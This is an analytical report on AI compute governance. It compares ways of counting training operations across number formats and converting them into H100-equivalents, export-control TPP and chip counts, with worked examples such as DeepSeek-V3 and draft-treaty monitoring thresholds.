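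*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports low-precision results that differ significantly from the predictions of Kumar and colleagues' law. Its own law accounts separately for exponent bits, mantissa bits and the size of the blocks that share a scaling factor. It also finds that training in a narrow format on more than a certain amount of data makes the model worse. Larger models, more bits and smaller blocks all raise that limit. If this holds for large runs, the value of an FP4 operation falls as training goes on. The tests by Agrusa and colleagues partly fit that pattern. When they put every layer in NVFP4, the loss gap grew throughout training.

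Researchers haven't settled on one formula. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still uses an effective parameter count that levels off as bits increase, but only for the weights. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), which analyses a simplified model, describes the understanding of low-precision scaling as "predominantly empirical". A legislator who wanted to weight operations by their effect on capability would have no stable conversion factor to write into law. The 2024 factor for a 4-bit operation, 0.19, is far too low for current training recipes.

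### One model counted both ways

Agrusa and colleagues trained the same mixture-of-experts model in BF16 and in NVFP4. The model has 3 billion active parameters and each run used 1 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP for each run.

Suppose 85% of the NVFP4 run's operations were in FP4 and the rest in BF16. Weighting by bits would multiply its total operation count by 0.85 × 4/16 + 0.15, or about 0.36. By the earlier estimate, closing the run's 0.81% loss gap would take about 28% more tokens, so it was equivalent to about 1/1.28, or 78%, of the BF16 run. With the FP4 speedups measured on dense models, it would take 50–70% as much chip time as the BF16 run.

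| Measure | BF16 run | NVFP4 run | NVFP4 as a fraction of BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, counted equally | 1.8 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^22 | 1 |
| Operations, weighted by bits | 1.8 × 10^22 | 6.5 × 10^21 | 0.36 |
| BF16 operations needed for the same loss | 1.8 × 10^22 | about 1.4 × 10^22 | 0.78 |
| Chip time on Blackwell | Not reported | Not reported | About 0.5–0.7 |

As a measure of capability, equal counting is too high by 28%, while weighting by bit width is too low by a factor of more than two. On this evidence, 10^25 operations in a mostly FP4 run are equivalent to about 7.8 × 10^24 in BF16. The 28% overcount is smaller than the 30% error the Commission already tolerates, though it could be larger in a longer run.

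*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use thresholds to pick out potentially risky models for closer scrutiny. Equal counting is better for that purpose. Weighting operations by bit width would let a developer perform 2.8 times as many operations before reaching 10^25 by switching most of the run to FP4, and the resulting model would be much more capable than a BF16 model at the same threshold. Equal counting creates no similar loophole for higher-precision formats, because going beyond 16 bits adds almost nothing to a model's effective size.

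Equal counting is also easier to apply. A regulator can calculate 6ND without knowing the training format, which outsiders often can't establish. Bit-weighting requires the format of every layer, and even then the number of bits to count can be unclear. An NVFP4 value takes 4 bits, or 4.5 if its share of the scaling factor is included. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run rounded values to 4 bits and then multiplied them in 16-bit precision, so its weighted total depends on which of the two is counted. Equal counting would give a misleading total for a model trained mainly in 1 or 2 bits, because each operation achieves much less. No developer has reported a frontier model trained that way.

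Bit-weighting is meant to track hardware use, on the assumption that an operation with half the bits takes half the time. US export controls rate chips on this principle. In real training runs, low-precision operations take longer than their weights imply. The NVFP4 run above probably took 1.4 to 1.9 times as much chip time as its weighted total implies, and FP8 training on an H100 takes about 72% as long as BF16 training, rather than 50%. On Rubin, the assumption fails even at peak speeds, because an FP8 operation takes 23% as long as a BF16 one, rather than 50%.

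An analyst checking a run against a declared stock of chips should therefore leave the operations unweighted and account for the format only in the throughput. Weighting the operations by bits and then dividing by an FP4 throughput would count the format twice. For the NVFP4 run above, this would make the chip count too low by a factor of 2.8.

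## Units for adding up different chips

Large developers often own several kinds of chip, such as H100s, Rubins and TPUs (Google's AI chips), so an analyst needs a common unit to compare a training run with their stock. Researchers mostly use H100-equivalents, US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), and the Chinese government publishes national totals in EFLOPS. All three start from peak speeds. For many chips the choice hardly matters, but one Rubin can count as 4 to 18 H100s, or as 25 if the analyst uses NVIDIA's sparse headline figure.

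### H100-equivalents

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one H100. For a stock with several types of chip,

H100e = sum over chip types of: number of chips × (chip's peak / H100's peak)

Epoch AI uses dense 8-bit peaks, in either FP8 or INT8, for both the H100 and the chip being converted, so the H100's figure is 1,979 TFLOP/s. If a chip's fastest rate is in a format wider than 8 bits, Epoch AI uses that rate instead. It chose the H100 as the unit because that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because readers find a number of familiar chips easier to grasp than operations per second.

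Epoch AI measures chip sales and data centres in H100e. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also uses the unit for the computing power that developers use, whether or not they own it. Counting chips alone can understate growth in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Measured in H100e, shipments doubled to 2 million because more of the chips were a faster type.

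Older figures often use 16-bit peaks, including Epoch AI's 2024 estimates of companies' chip stocks and the supercomputer rankings by Pilz and colleagues. But Pilz and colleagues decided which systems were large enough to include by comparing each system's highest speed in any 32-, 16- or 8-bit format. They projected that the leading supercomputer of 2030 would reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits, or about 20 million H100e. A reader who mistook this for an 8-bit figure would get 10 million.

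### Total processing performance

The US Commerce Department's export-control agency defines TPP in the technical notes to its chip rules. The text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's highest theoretical rate of multiply-adds, in trillions per second. Each multiply-add counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the TFLOP/s or TOPS figure on the data sheet. Multiplying that figure by the bit length gives an H100 a score of 15,832 in both BF16 (989.5 × 16) and FP8 (1,979 × 8).

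The notes settle several choices that Epoch AI and other analysts have to make for themselves:

- The bit length is that of the wider input to the multiplication. A chip that multiplies FP4 by FP8 therefore counts as 8-bit, and the width of the running sum doesn't matter.
- If a chip supports several formats, the one with the highest TPP counts.
- The exporter uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure.
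- For chips that support sparsity, the exporter uses the dense speed.

Rubin's score is therefore 35,000 × 4 = 140,000, the same as its FP8 score of 17,500 × 8. Using the sparse figure of 50 PFLOP/s would have given 200,000.

Export rules use TPP to determine which chips need a licence. The main threshold is 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 TFLOP/s at 16 bits or 600 TOPS at 8 bits. The A100, with 4,992, is just above it. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also needs a licence if its "performance density", or TPP per square millimetre of advanced logic silicon, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could combine many small chips that each fell below the main threshold. A second tier, with fewer restricted destinations, covers slower or less dense chips.

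The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept this definition when it relaxed the policy on exports to China and Macau in January 2026. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, the agency now considers licence applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a company blog post, calculates a TPP of 15,832 for NVIDIA's H200 and 20,800 for AMD's MI325X, so both qualify. Even the slower version of the B200 has a TPP of 36,000, far above the limit.

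The same rule limits quantity without using TPP. A company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half its shipments of that chip to US customers for use in the United States. Both counts are of the same chip, so the number format makes no difference.

Exporters also add up TPP across whole shipments. *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, in CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of the regulations, requires applicants to add up the TPP of every chip and state the total for each item on the licence application. An order for 1,000 Rubins would total 140 million TPP.

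These totals would have mattered most under the January 2025 "diffusion" rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote to control the spread of advanced AI models and large clusters of chips. The rule would have given many countries an allocation of about 790 million TPP each through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s or 5,600 Rubins. In May 2025 the agency announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so the allocations never took effect. The August 2026 text still contains an instruction for exports to countries with a "per-country TPP allocation".

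### EFLOPS in Chinese statistics

China's government states the country's computing power in EFLOPS, or 10^18 operations per second. An October 2023 plan set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, has stated its national totals in FP32, converting the capacity of AI servers to that format. Some later official figures for AI computing alone are in FP16.

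One EFLOPS is equivalent to about 505 H100s at their dense FP8 peak, 1,010 at their dense BF16 peak, or 15,000 in ordinary FP32 arithmetic, which an H100 performs outside its tensor cores at only 67 TFLOP/s. Depending on the format, the 300 EFLOPS target could therefore be equivalent to 150,000 H100s or to 4.5 million. The target also covers conventional servers, which contribute little to AI training. An analyst can't convert such a total to H100e without knowing the format, how the statisticians converted AI chips to that format, and how much of the total is AI hardware.

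### Rubin, a TPU and an Ascend chip

The 16-bit method divides Rubin's BF16 peak of 4,000 TFLOP/s by the H100's 989 TFLOP/s, which gives 4.0 H100e. The 8-bit method gives 17,500 / 1,979, or 8.8, and TPP gives the same ratio (140,000 / 15,832). Comparing each chip in its fastest format gives 17.7, since Rubin's FP4 peak is 35,000 TFLOP/s and the H100's FP8 peak is 1,979 TFLOP/s. Using Rubin's sparse peak of 50 PFLOP/s instead raises the ratio to 25.

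Google's TPUv7 has a peak of 2,307 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 4,614 TFLOP/s in FP8. It counts as 2.3 H100e whether measured by 16-bit performance, 8-bit performance or TPP. It has no FP4 hardware, so its fastest format is FP8, which gives the same ratio.

Huawei's Ascend 910C is harder to rate because its specifications are uncertain. Epoch AI uses a range of 780 to 800 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. It found no published INT8 speed, so it assumes one about twice as high. At the top of these ranges, a 910C counts as 0.81 H100e at both 8 and 16 bits. Epoch AI derived the 8-bit speed from the 16-bit one, so this agreement isn't evidence that either figure is right.

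The table adds four more chips for comparison. The last column compares a chip's dense FP4 peak with the H100's dense FP8 peak.

| Chip | TPP | H100e, 16-bit | H100e, 8-bit | H100e by TPP | FP4 against H100's FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 4,400 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.28 | No FP4 hardware |
| A100 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | No FP4 hardware |
| Ascend 910C | 12,800 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | No FP4 hardware |
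| TPUv7 | 36,912 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | No FP4 hardware |
| B200, GB200 rack | 40,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| B300, GB300 rack | 60,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 17.7 |

### Limits in proposed agreements

Some proposals for international agreements on AI would set limits in H100-equivalents (H100e). In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, published a draft treaty that would require countries to place any cluster of more than 16 H100e under monitoring. The limit is so low that whether even a single Rubin would be subject to monitoring depends on the choice of unit.

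Three Rubins count as 12 H100e at 16 bits and would escape monitoring, but two count as 17.7 at 8 bits or by TPP and would exceed the limit. A single Rubin would exceed it if inspectors compared the chip's FP4 peak with the H100's FP8 peak. The choice of unit doesn't matter for the TPUv7, since six count as 14 H100e and seven as 16.3 in every unit.

A treaty could avoid the problem by stating its limit in TPP, or by defining H100e with a specific format and a dense peak. Governments already use TPP, and manufacturers already calculate it. But it is based on whichever format gives each chip the highest value, so a B300 cluster would reach the limit with fewer chips than a B200 cluster, even though the two chips have the same peaks in BF16 and FP8.

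### When the choice of format matters

Epoch AI acknowledges that comparing chips at a different bit width, or by TPP, can change the ratios between them. It argues that the choice usually doesn't matter because peak speed tends to scale inversely with bit width. If halving the width doubles every chip's speed, each chip's speed times width is the same in every format, and so is the ratio between any two chips. The A100, B200 and TPUv7 all follow this pattern.

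A Rubin's value in H100 equivalents (H100e) depends on the number format, because its FP8 peak is 4.4 times its BF16 peak, while the H100's is only twice. Suppose one developer has 50,000 Rubins and another has 300,000 H100s. The Rubins are equivalent to 202,000 H100s at 16 bits and 442,000 at 8 bits, so which developer has more computing power depends on the format. This factor of 2.2 is larger than the uncertainty in many chip counts. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales are mostly within a factor of about 1.5 of the central estimate.

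National comparisons will shift for the same reason. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. As Rubins replace older chips in American data centres, the US share will grow faster in 8-bit H100e than in 16-bit H100e.

The B300 breaks the pattern only in FP4, where it is 1.5 times as fast as the B200. A B300 therefore counts as 3.8 H100s in TPP instead of 2.5, even if its owner trains only in BF16. The TPU v4 breaks the pattern in the other direction because Google lists its peak as 275 trillion operations per second in both BF16 and INT8. It therefore counts for half as much in 8-bit H100e as in 16-bit.

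A chip's ratings can also fit the pattern without the chip offering the same benefit in training. The A100 and the Ascend 910C have no FP8 hardware, and their 8-bit ratings are for INT8, a format that developers rarely use for training. An A100 counts as 0.32 H100e at 8 bits. But an H100 is perhaps 1.38 times as fast when it trains in FP8 as in BF16, while the A100 has to stay in 16 bits, so an A100 is worth only about 0.23 of an H100 training in FP8.

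For some Chinese chips, conflicting specifications matter as much as the choice of unit. Epoch AI rates the Siyuan 590, made by the Beijing company Cambricon, at 0.26 H100e, based on a reported INT8 speed of 512 TOPS. Other reports give an FP16 speed of 345 TFLOP/s, which is 0.35 H100e at 16 bits. A TPP of 4,493, which the press attributed to the research firm Bernstein, gives 0.28 H100e. These specifications can't all be right, since 345 TFLOP/s at 16 bits implies a TPP of at least 5,520.

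To check a training run against a chip stock stated in H100e, an analyst should first convert the total back into actual chips. Suppose a developer has Rubins totalling 500,000 H100e under Epoch AI's 8-bit definition, or about 56,600 chips. In BF16 at 40% utilisation, those chips deliver about 9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. An analyst who treated the total as 500,000 real H100s would get 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in the same format and at the same utilisation, more than twice as much.

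### Memory and interconnect

None of these units counts memory or the links between chips. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts, lists the shortcomings of computing metrics in order of importance, starting with the fact that data sheets give peak speeds. The series also describes an alternative, traversed edges per second, which reflects both arithmetic and interconnect. This measure comes from supercomputing, where the Graph500 ranking uses it, but AI analysts rarely use it.

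Units based on peak arithmetic speed don't account for memory. The H200 counts as exactly 1 H100e because it has the same peak speeds as the H100, even though it has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB.

NVIDIA has designed chips around such gaps in the export controls. The 2022 rule applied to chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and link bandwidth, so NVIDIA sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, with slower links and the same arithmetic speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced those thresholds with simpler criteria based on TPP and performance density. NVIDIA then introduced the H20, which has a TPP of only 2,368, or 0.15 H100e, but a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s, higher than the H100's 3,350. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025. The January 2026 rule sets a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB/s, well above the H20's figure,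 so a chip like the H20 would pass both performance tests for case-by-case review. Applicants must also report a chip's interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power.

Memory bandwidth matters most in inference, when a finished model generates text. To produce one token, a chip has to read all the model's active weights from memory. A dense model with 70 billion parameters stored in FP8 occupies 70 GB. An H100 can read 3,350 GB per second, so for a single user it produces at most 48 tokens per second. At 2 operations per parameter, that is 6.7 TFLOP/s, or 0.3% of the chip's FP8 peak. An H200, which reads 4,800 GB per second, could produce up to 69 tokens per second.

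Serving many users at once makes better use of a chip's arithmetic units, because the chip can read the weights once for all the users. But each user's conversation also takes up memory, so memory capacity limits how many users the chip can serve. Developers spread the weights of large models over many chips, so the speed of the links between chips matters too.

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a measure of inference capacity that accounts for this. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and inter-chip communication as well as FLOP/s. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index keeps the workload fixed and scores chips in GB300 equivalents. On the agentic workloads it models, in which an AI system carries out many-step tasks, a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, although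 its peak 8-bit FLOP/s is only 2.5 times as high.

The links account for part of that difference. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 in a 72-GPU rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 on an eight-GPU board, although both use the same silicon and their BF16 and FP8 peaks differ by only 11%. The effect is large enough to change estimates of the industry's growth rate. Li's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* combines the index with chip sales data and finds that total 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6× over the same period.

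The index is a poor guide to training, though. A training step processes a large batch of tokens together, so the chip does far more arithmetic for each weight it reads. In NVIDIA's FP8 training tests with Llama 3.1 405B, a GB300 delivered 2,585 TFLOP/s and an H100 784, a ratio of 3.3. That is somewhat above the ratio of 2.5 between the chips' peaks, but far below the inference ratio of 25. An analyst who used the inference ratio to convert GB300s to H100s would overestimate the training compute they could deliver in a given time by a factor of more than seven.

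Peak ratios can also undervalue a chip in training. Xue and colleagues measured 324 TFLOP/s at 16 bits on each of the Ascend 910C's two dies, or 648 TFLOP/s for the whole chip. An H100 can sustain at most about 731 TFLOP/s in large BF16 multiplications. By these figures, a 910C is worth at least 0.89 of an H100, rather than the 0.81 given by their peak ratio. This doesn't count losses from software and communication, which could well be larger on Huawei's less established systems.

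## One training run converted to chips under different conventions

The example run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days has to average 6.43 × 10^18 useful operations per second, whatever its number format. Dividing that rate by the useful throughput of one chip gives the chip count. Each convention is a different assumption about that throughput.

### The run on H100s

| Assumption | TFLOP/s per chip | Chips needed |
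|---|---|---|
| 40% of the dense BF16 peak | 396 | 16,250 |
| FP8, measured as 1.4 times as fast as BF16 | 554 | 11,600 |
| 40% of the dense FP8 peak | 792 | 8,120 |
| 40% of the sparse FP8 peak | 1,583 | 4,060 |

The top row is realistic for a BF16 run, since Meta got about 400 TFLOP/s from each H100 when training Llama 3.1 405B. The second row has the same conditions plus a speedup within the range that developers have measured.

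The third row applies a BF16 utilisation to the FP8 peak, which requires 792 TFLOP/s per chip. That appears physically possible. NVIDIA's *Performance Summary Archive* lists 784 TFLOP/s for Llama 3.1 405B in FP8 on 1,024 H100s, but this comes from a short, tuned benchmark. NVIDIA measured an FP8 speedup of 1.53 for this model, so the same benchmark would reach about 510 TFLOP/s in BF16, or 52% of peak. An analyst who assumes benchmark conditions should assume them for both formats, which gives about 12,600 chips in BF16 and 8,200 in FP8.

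The last row isn't achievable because it requires 80% of the dense FP8 peak. At the clock speeds that Pedersen and colleagues measured, even a continuous BF16 multiplication would reach at most 74% of the BF16 peak, and FP8 is unlikely to reach a higher percentage of its own peak.

Even 11,600 may be too low, because the example is a mixture-of-experts model, and these tend to run slowly. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports 368 TFLOP/s per H100 for DeepSeek-V3 in FP8. NVIDIA counts about 260 GFLOP per token for DeepSeek-V3, while 6N gives 222, so the equivalent throughput under 6ND is about 314 TFLOP/s. At that speed the run would need 20,500 H100s, more than in the BF16 row. The example model has over seven times as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3, so its matrices may be larger and its throughput somewhat higher.

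### The run on other chips

The table below applies 40% to each dense peak and to any sparse peak the vendor advertises. The B200 and Rubin peaks come from NVIDIA. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists the peaks for the TPUv7, which Google also calls TPU7x.

| Chip | BF16, dense | FP8, dense | FP4, dense | Highest sparse peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16,250 | 8,120 | Not supported | 4,060 |
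| B200, HGX board | 7,140 | 3,570 | 1,790 | 890 |
| Rubin | 4,020 | 920 | 460 | 320 |
| TPU7x | 6,970 | 3,480 | Not supported | None listed |
| Ascend 910C | 20,600 | Not supported | Not supported | None listed |

The Ascend row uses a system-level figure from Huawei. In the company keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) gives up to 300 PFLOP/s for 384 Ascend 910Cs, or 781 TFLOP/s per chip, but doesn't specify the number format. This is consistent with the 16-bit peak of up to 800 TFLOP/s in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Assuming 40% of peak may be optimistic with Huawei's software.

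For Rubin, the highest and lowest counts differ by a factor of 12.5. No one has published training speeds for the chip, but NVIDIA projects that training mixture-of-experts models will take a quarter as many Rubins as B200s. In NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* for version 26.04 of its training software, a B200 on an eight-GPU board trains DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 at 2,815 tokens per second. At that speed, the example run would need about 10,300 B200s or, by NVIDIA's projection, about 2,600 Rubins. This Rubin count is well above the chip's FP8 count and below its BF16 count.

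With the same software, a GPU in a GB200 rack trains DeepSeek-V3 1.49 times as fast as a B200 on a board. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the difference between their peaks at only 10%. The rest of the speedup probably comes from the rack's faster links, which matter especially when tokens are sent to experts on other GPUs. If a developer declares "B200s" without naming the system, an analyst could reach two different chip counts.

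The chip counts in the FP4 column are too low for current software. They require 3,600 TFLOP/s from each B200, but Llama 3.1 405B reached only 2,866 in NVFP4 on the faster GB200. Mixture-of-experts models gain even less from the format. In the 26.08 version of NVIDIA's *Performance Summary*, Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA pretrained in NVFP4, runs only 2% faster in NVFP4 than in MXFP8 on the GB200 and 4% faster on the GB300.

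### Comparing the run with a mixed stock

Suppose the developer has declared four types of chip. The table converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dense peak.

| Chip | Number declared | H100e at 16 bits | H100e at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| B200, HGX board | 1,000 | 2,270 | 2,270 |
| Ascend 910C | 1,000 | 790 | 790 |
| Rubin | 1,500 | 6,070 | 13,260 |
| Total | 6,500 | 12,130 | 19,320 |

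At 40% utilisation, the run needs 16,250 H100e at 16 bits, so the stock is a quarter too small and would take about 121 days to finish the run. At 8 bits, the run needs 8,120 H100e, and the stock appears 2.4 times as large as necessary. An analyst who mixes the units by comparing the 16-bit requirement with the 8-bit stock would also conclude that the developer had enough chips.

Almost all of the disagreement over the stock comes from the Rubins, and the choice of unit hardly matters for older hardware. For example, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) reports that xAI's Colossus cluster had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200 chips in June 2025, which come to about 276,000 H100e at either bit width.

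Whether the mixed stock could really have done the run depends on the training format. In BF16 it would have fallen short. For an FP8 run, the analyst can add up estimated throughputs instead of H100e:

- 3,000 H100s at 554 TFLOP/s deliver 1.66 × 10^18 FLOP/s.
- 1,000 B200s at about 1,200 TFLOP/s (40% of the BF16 peak, times an FP8 speedup of 1.33) deliver 1.20 × 10^18.
- 1,000 Ascend 910Cs stay in BF16 and deliver 0.31 × 10^18.

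The 1,500 Rubins have to supply the remaining 3.26 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 2,170 TFLOP/s each. That is only 12% of Rubin's dense FP8 peak, and the GB300 has already reached 2,615 TFLOP/s with Llama 3.1 405B in FP8. The stock would therefore probably be enough for an FP8 run of a dense model, but with a much smaller margin than the 8-bit totals suggest. A mixture-of-experts model would run more slowly on all four chips.

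This sum also assumes that every chip works on the same run. A developer would struggle to combine NVIDIA and Huawei chips in one training job, so an analyst should also check whether the largest compatible group could complete the run alone.

### Testing four conventions on DeepSeek-V3

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives both the inputs to 6ND and the chip-hours, so DeepSeek-V3 allows a direct test. Pretraining took 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.664 million H800-hours, and the H800 has the same peak arithmetic throughput as the H100. The first three conventions below assume 40% utilisation. The fourth uses throughput measured on the same type of chip in the same number format.

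| Convention | Data needed | Stability across generations | Ease of manipulation | Estimated hours, millions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 peak for every run | Chip type | Poor from Rubin on | Low | 2.31 | −13% |
| Dense peak in the training format | Chip type, training format | Poor | High, through the stated format | 1.15 | −57% |
| Highest dense peak in any format | Chip type | Very poor | Low for developers, higher for vendors | 1.15 | −57% |
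| Achieved throughput | Chip type, format, speed of a similar run | Good if the figures are recent | Moderate | 2.94 from Ling-1T, 1.16 from Llama 3.1 405B | +11% or −56% |

The BF16 convention works well here partly by luck, because it leaves out both the speedup from FP8 and the slowness of mixture-of-experts training, and these two errors nearly cancel. DeepSeek averaged 343 TFLOP/s in FP8. If FP8 made its software 38% faster, as NVIDIA estimated, the same run in BF16 would have reached about 250 TFLOP/s, or 25% of peak.

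DeepSeek-V3 was trained in FP8, which is also the H800's fastest format, so the second and third conventions give the same estimate for it. They give different estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta trained it in BF16 on chips that also support FP8. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours. The first two conventions both use the BF16 peak and give 26.7 million, which is 13% too low. The highest-peak convention gives 13.3 million, which is 57% too low.

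Estimating from achieved throughput works only if the reference model is similar. Ant Group's Ling-1T, another mixture-of-experts model trained in FP8 on Hopper chips, ran at about 310 TFLOP/s and gives an estimate within 11%. NVIDIA's benchmark of Llama 3.1 405B also used FP8 on Hopper chips, but that model is dense, and using its 784 TFLOP/s produces as large an error as using the FP8 peak.

The training compute and the throughput figure must also count operations the same way. Dividing 6ND by the 338 TFLOP/s that NVIDIA once listed for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s gives 2.70 million GPU-hours. This is almost exactly right, but only because NVIDIA counts more operations per token than 6ND does, which offsets its test running more slowly than the actual training run. Using the test's tokens per second instead gives 3.17 million GPU-hours, which is 19% too high.

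When DeepSeek published its report in December 2024, analysts didn't have Ling-1T or NVIDIA's tests to work from. Such data are now easier to find and can fill some gaps in developers' reports. For example, NVIDIA hasn't disclosed the chip-hours for Nemotron 3 Ultra, but its software trains that model in MXFP8 at 2,528 tokens per second on a GB200 and 3,552 on a GB300. At those speeds, training on 20 trillion tokens would take about 2.2 million GB200-hours or 1.6 million GB300-hours.

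### Changes between generations

The same utilisation rate doesn't hold across chips, whichever peak the analyst uses. NVIDIA has trained DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300 at 1,648 TFLOP/s, or about 1,410 by the 6N count. The table compares this with the 314 TFLOP/s on the H100.

| Peak | Utilisation on H100 | Utilisation on GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 | 32% | 56% |
| Dense FP8 | 16% | 28% |
| Highest dense peak (FP8 on H100, FP4 on GB300) | 16% | 9% |

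Assuming 40% utilization of the BF16 peak would make the chip count about a fifth too low for the H100 and 40% too high for the GB300. Rubin will probably widen the gap, because its BF16 peak is only 1.8 times the B200's, while NVIDIA projects a fourfold gain in training.

The highest-peak convention can also mislead comparisons between chip generations, because vendors keep adding narrower formats. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* lists Google's newer TPU 8t at 12.6 PFLOP/s in FP4. That is 2.7 times the TPU7x's highest peak, which is in FP8, but a developer training in FP8 or BF16 would see a different gain.

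Achieved throughput can also change over time on the same hardware. NVIDIA says that better software made DeepSeek-V3 training 1.5 times as fast on the GB300 within six months. It also advertises a roughly threefold gain over the previous generation, but this compares the new GB300 record with an early GB200 result of 606 TFLOP/s. The GB200 has since reached 1,276 TFLOP/s, and the GB300 is only 1.28 times as fast with the same software. A conversion to chips should therefore use throughput measured at about the time of the run.

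### How a developer could mislead

A developer that wanted to hide other work could claim a wider format than it used, so that the declared run appeared to need more chips. At 40% of peak, the example run would occupy 4,020 Rubins in BF16 or 920 in FP8, so a developer that trained in FP8 but claimed BF16 could hide the use of as many as 3,100 chips. A developer whose declared stock was implausibly small for the run could instead claim FP8 or FP4, so that the run appeared to need fewer chips.

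Using the BF16 peak for every run removes this choice, but on Rubin it would overstate the chip count even for a run honestly reported as FP8. The highest-peak convention doesn't depend on what the developer reports either, but it does depend on the vendor's published figures, and vendors have commercial reasons to advertise high peaks.

A developer could also understate its achieved throughput. Inspectors can compare the reported figure with published results for similar models, but throughput varies even among honestly reported runs. Ant almost doubled the speed of its FP8 training through better software, so a throughput of half the expected value could mean either hidden work or poor engineering.

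### What a declaration should contain

The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing to a standard template. It belongs to the code's transparency chapter, dated 10 July 2025 (AGORA, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, 2025). The form includes several of the figures needed for the conversion, but developers give the more precise ones only to the EU's AI Office, when it requests them. The table lists the fields that others would need to repeat the conversion, with DeepSeek-V3 as an example.

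| Field | Entry for DeepSeek-V3 pretraining | In the EU form? |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | No, only total parameters |
| Tokens processed, counting repeats | 14.8 trillion | Partly, as the size of the training data |
| Training operations and what they include | 3.3 × 10^24 by 6ND, without attention | Yes, with the method in free text |
| Exact chip and system | H800 | Partly, as a chip name |
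| Chip-hours for each stage, including idle time | 2.664 million, possibly without idle time | Partly, as total hardware days |
| Number of chips and length of the run | 2,048 chips, about 54 days | Length only |
| Training format and its share of operations | FP8 for about 87%, wider formats for the rest | No |
| Average throughput over the run | 343 TFLOP/s | No |
| Peak behind any stated MFU, dense or sparse | 989 TFLOP/s, dense BF16 | No |

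The missing parameter count matters most. An official who used the total of 671 billion parameters would calculate 6 × 10^25 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, which is 18 times the correct figure.

The form lets the AI Office work out throughput without knowing the number format, by dividing the training operations by the hardware days. But the form requires only one significant figure for hardware days. DeepSeek-V3's 111,000 would become 1 × 10^5, which could mean anything from 95,000 to 150,000. The throughput could then be between about 255 and 400 TFLOP/s, a range too wide to show whether a quarter of the chips were used for something else.

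This check also fails if the developer calculated its operations from its hardware days, a method the European Commission (2025) allows in its guidelines. Dividing the result by the same hardware days returns the utilisation and peak that the developer assumed. The developer may disclose this in the form's free-text field for methodology, but a separate count from active parameters and tokens would avoid the problem. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a JRC report, also discusses the need for standardised methods.

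The form's field for training energy, in megawatt-hours to two significant figures, provides another check. A developer that understated its chip-hours would have to understate its energy use as well, and electricity meter readings could reveal that without anyone having to choose a number format.
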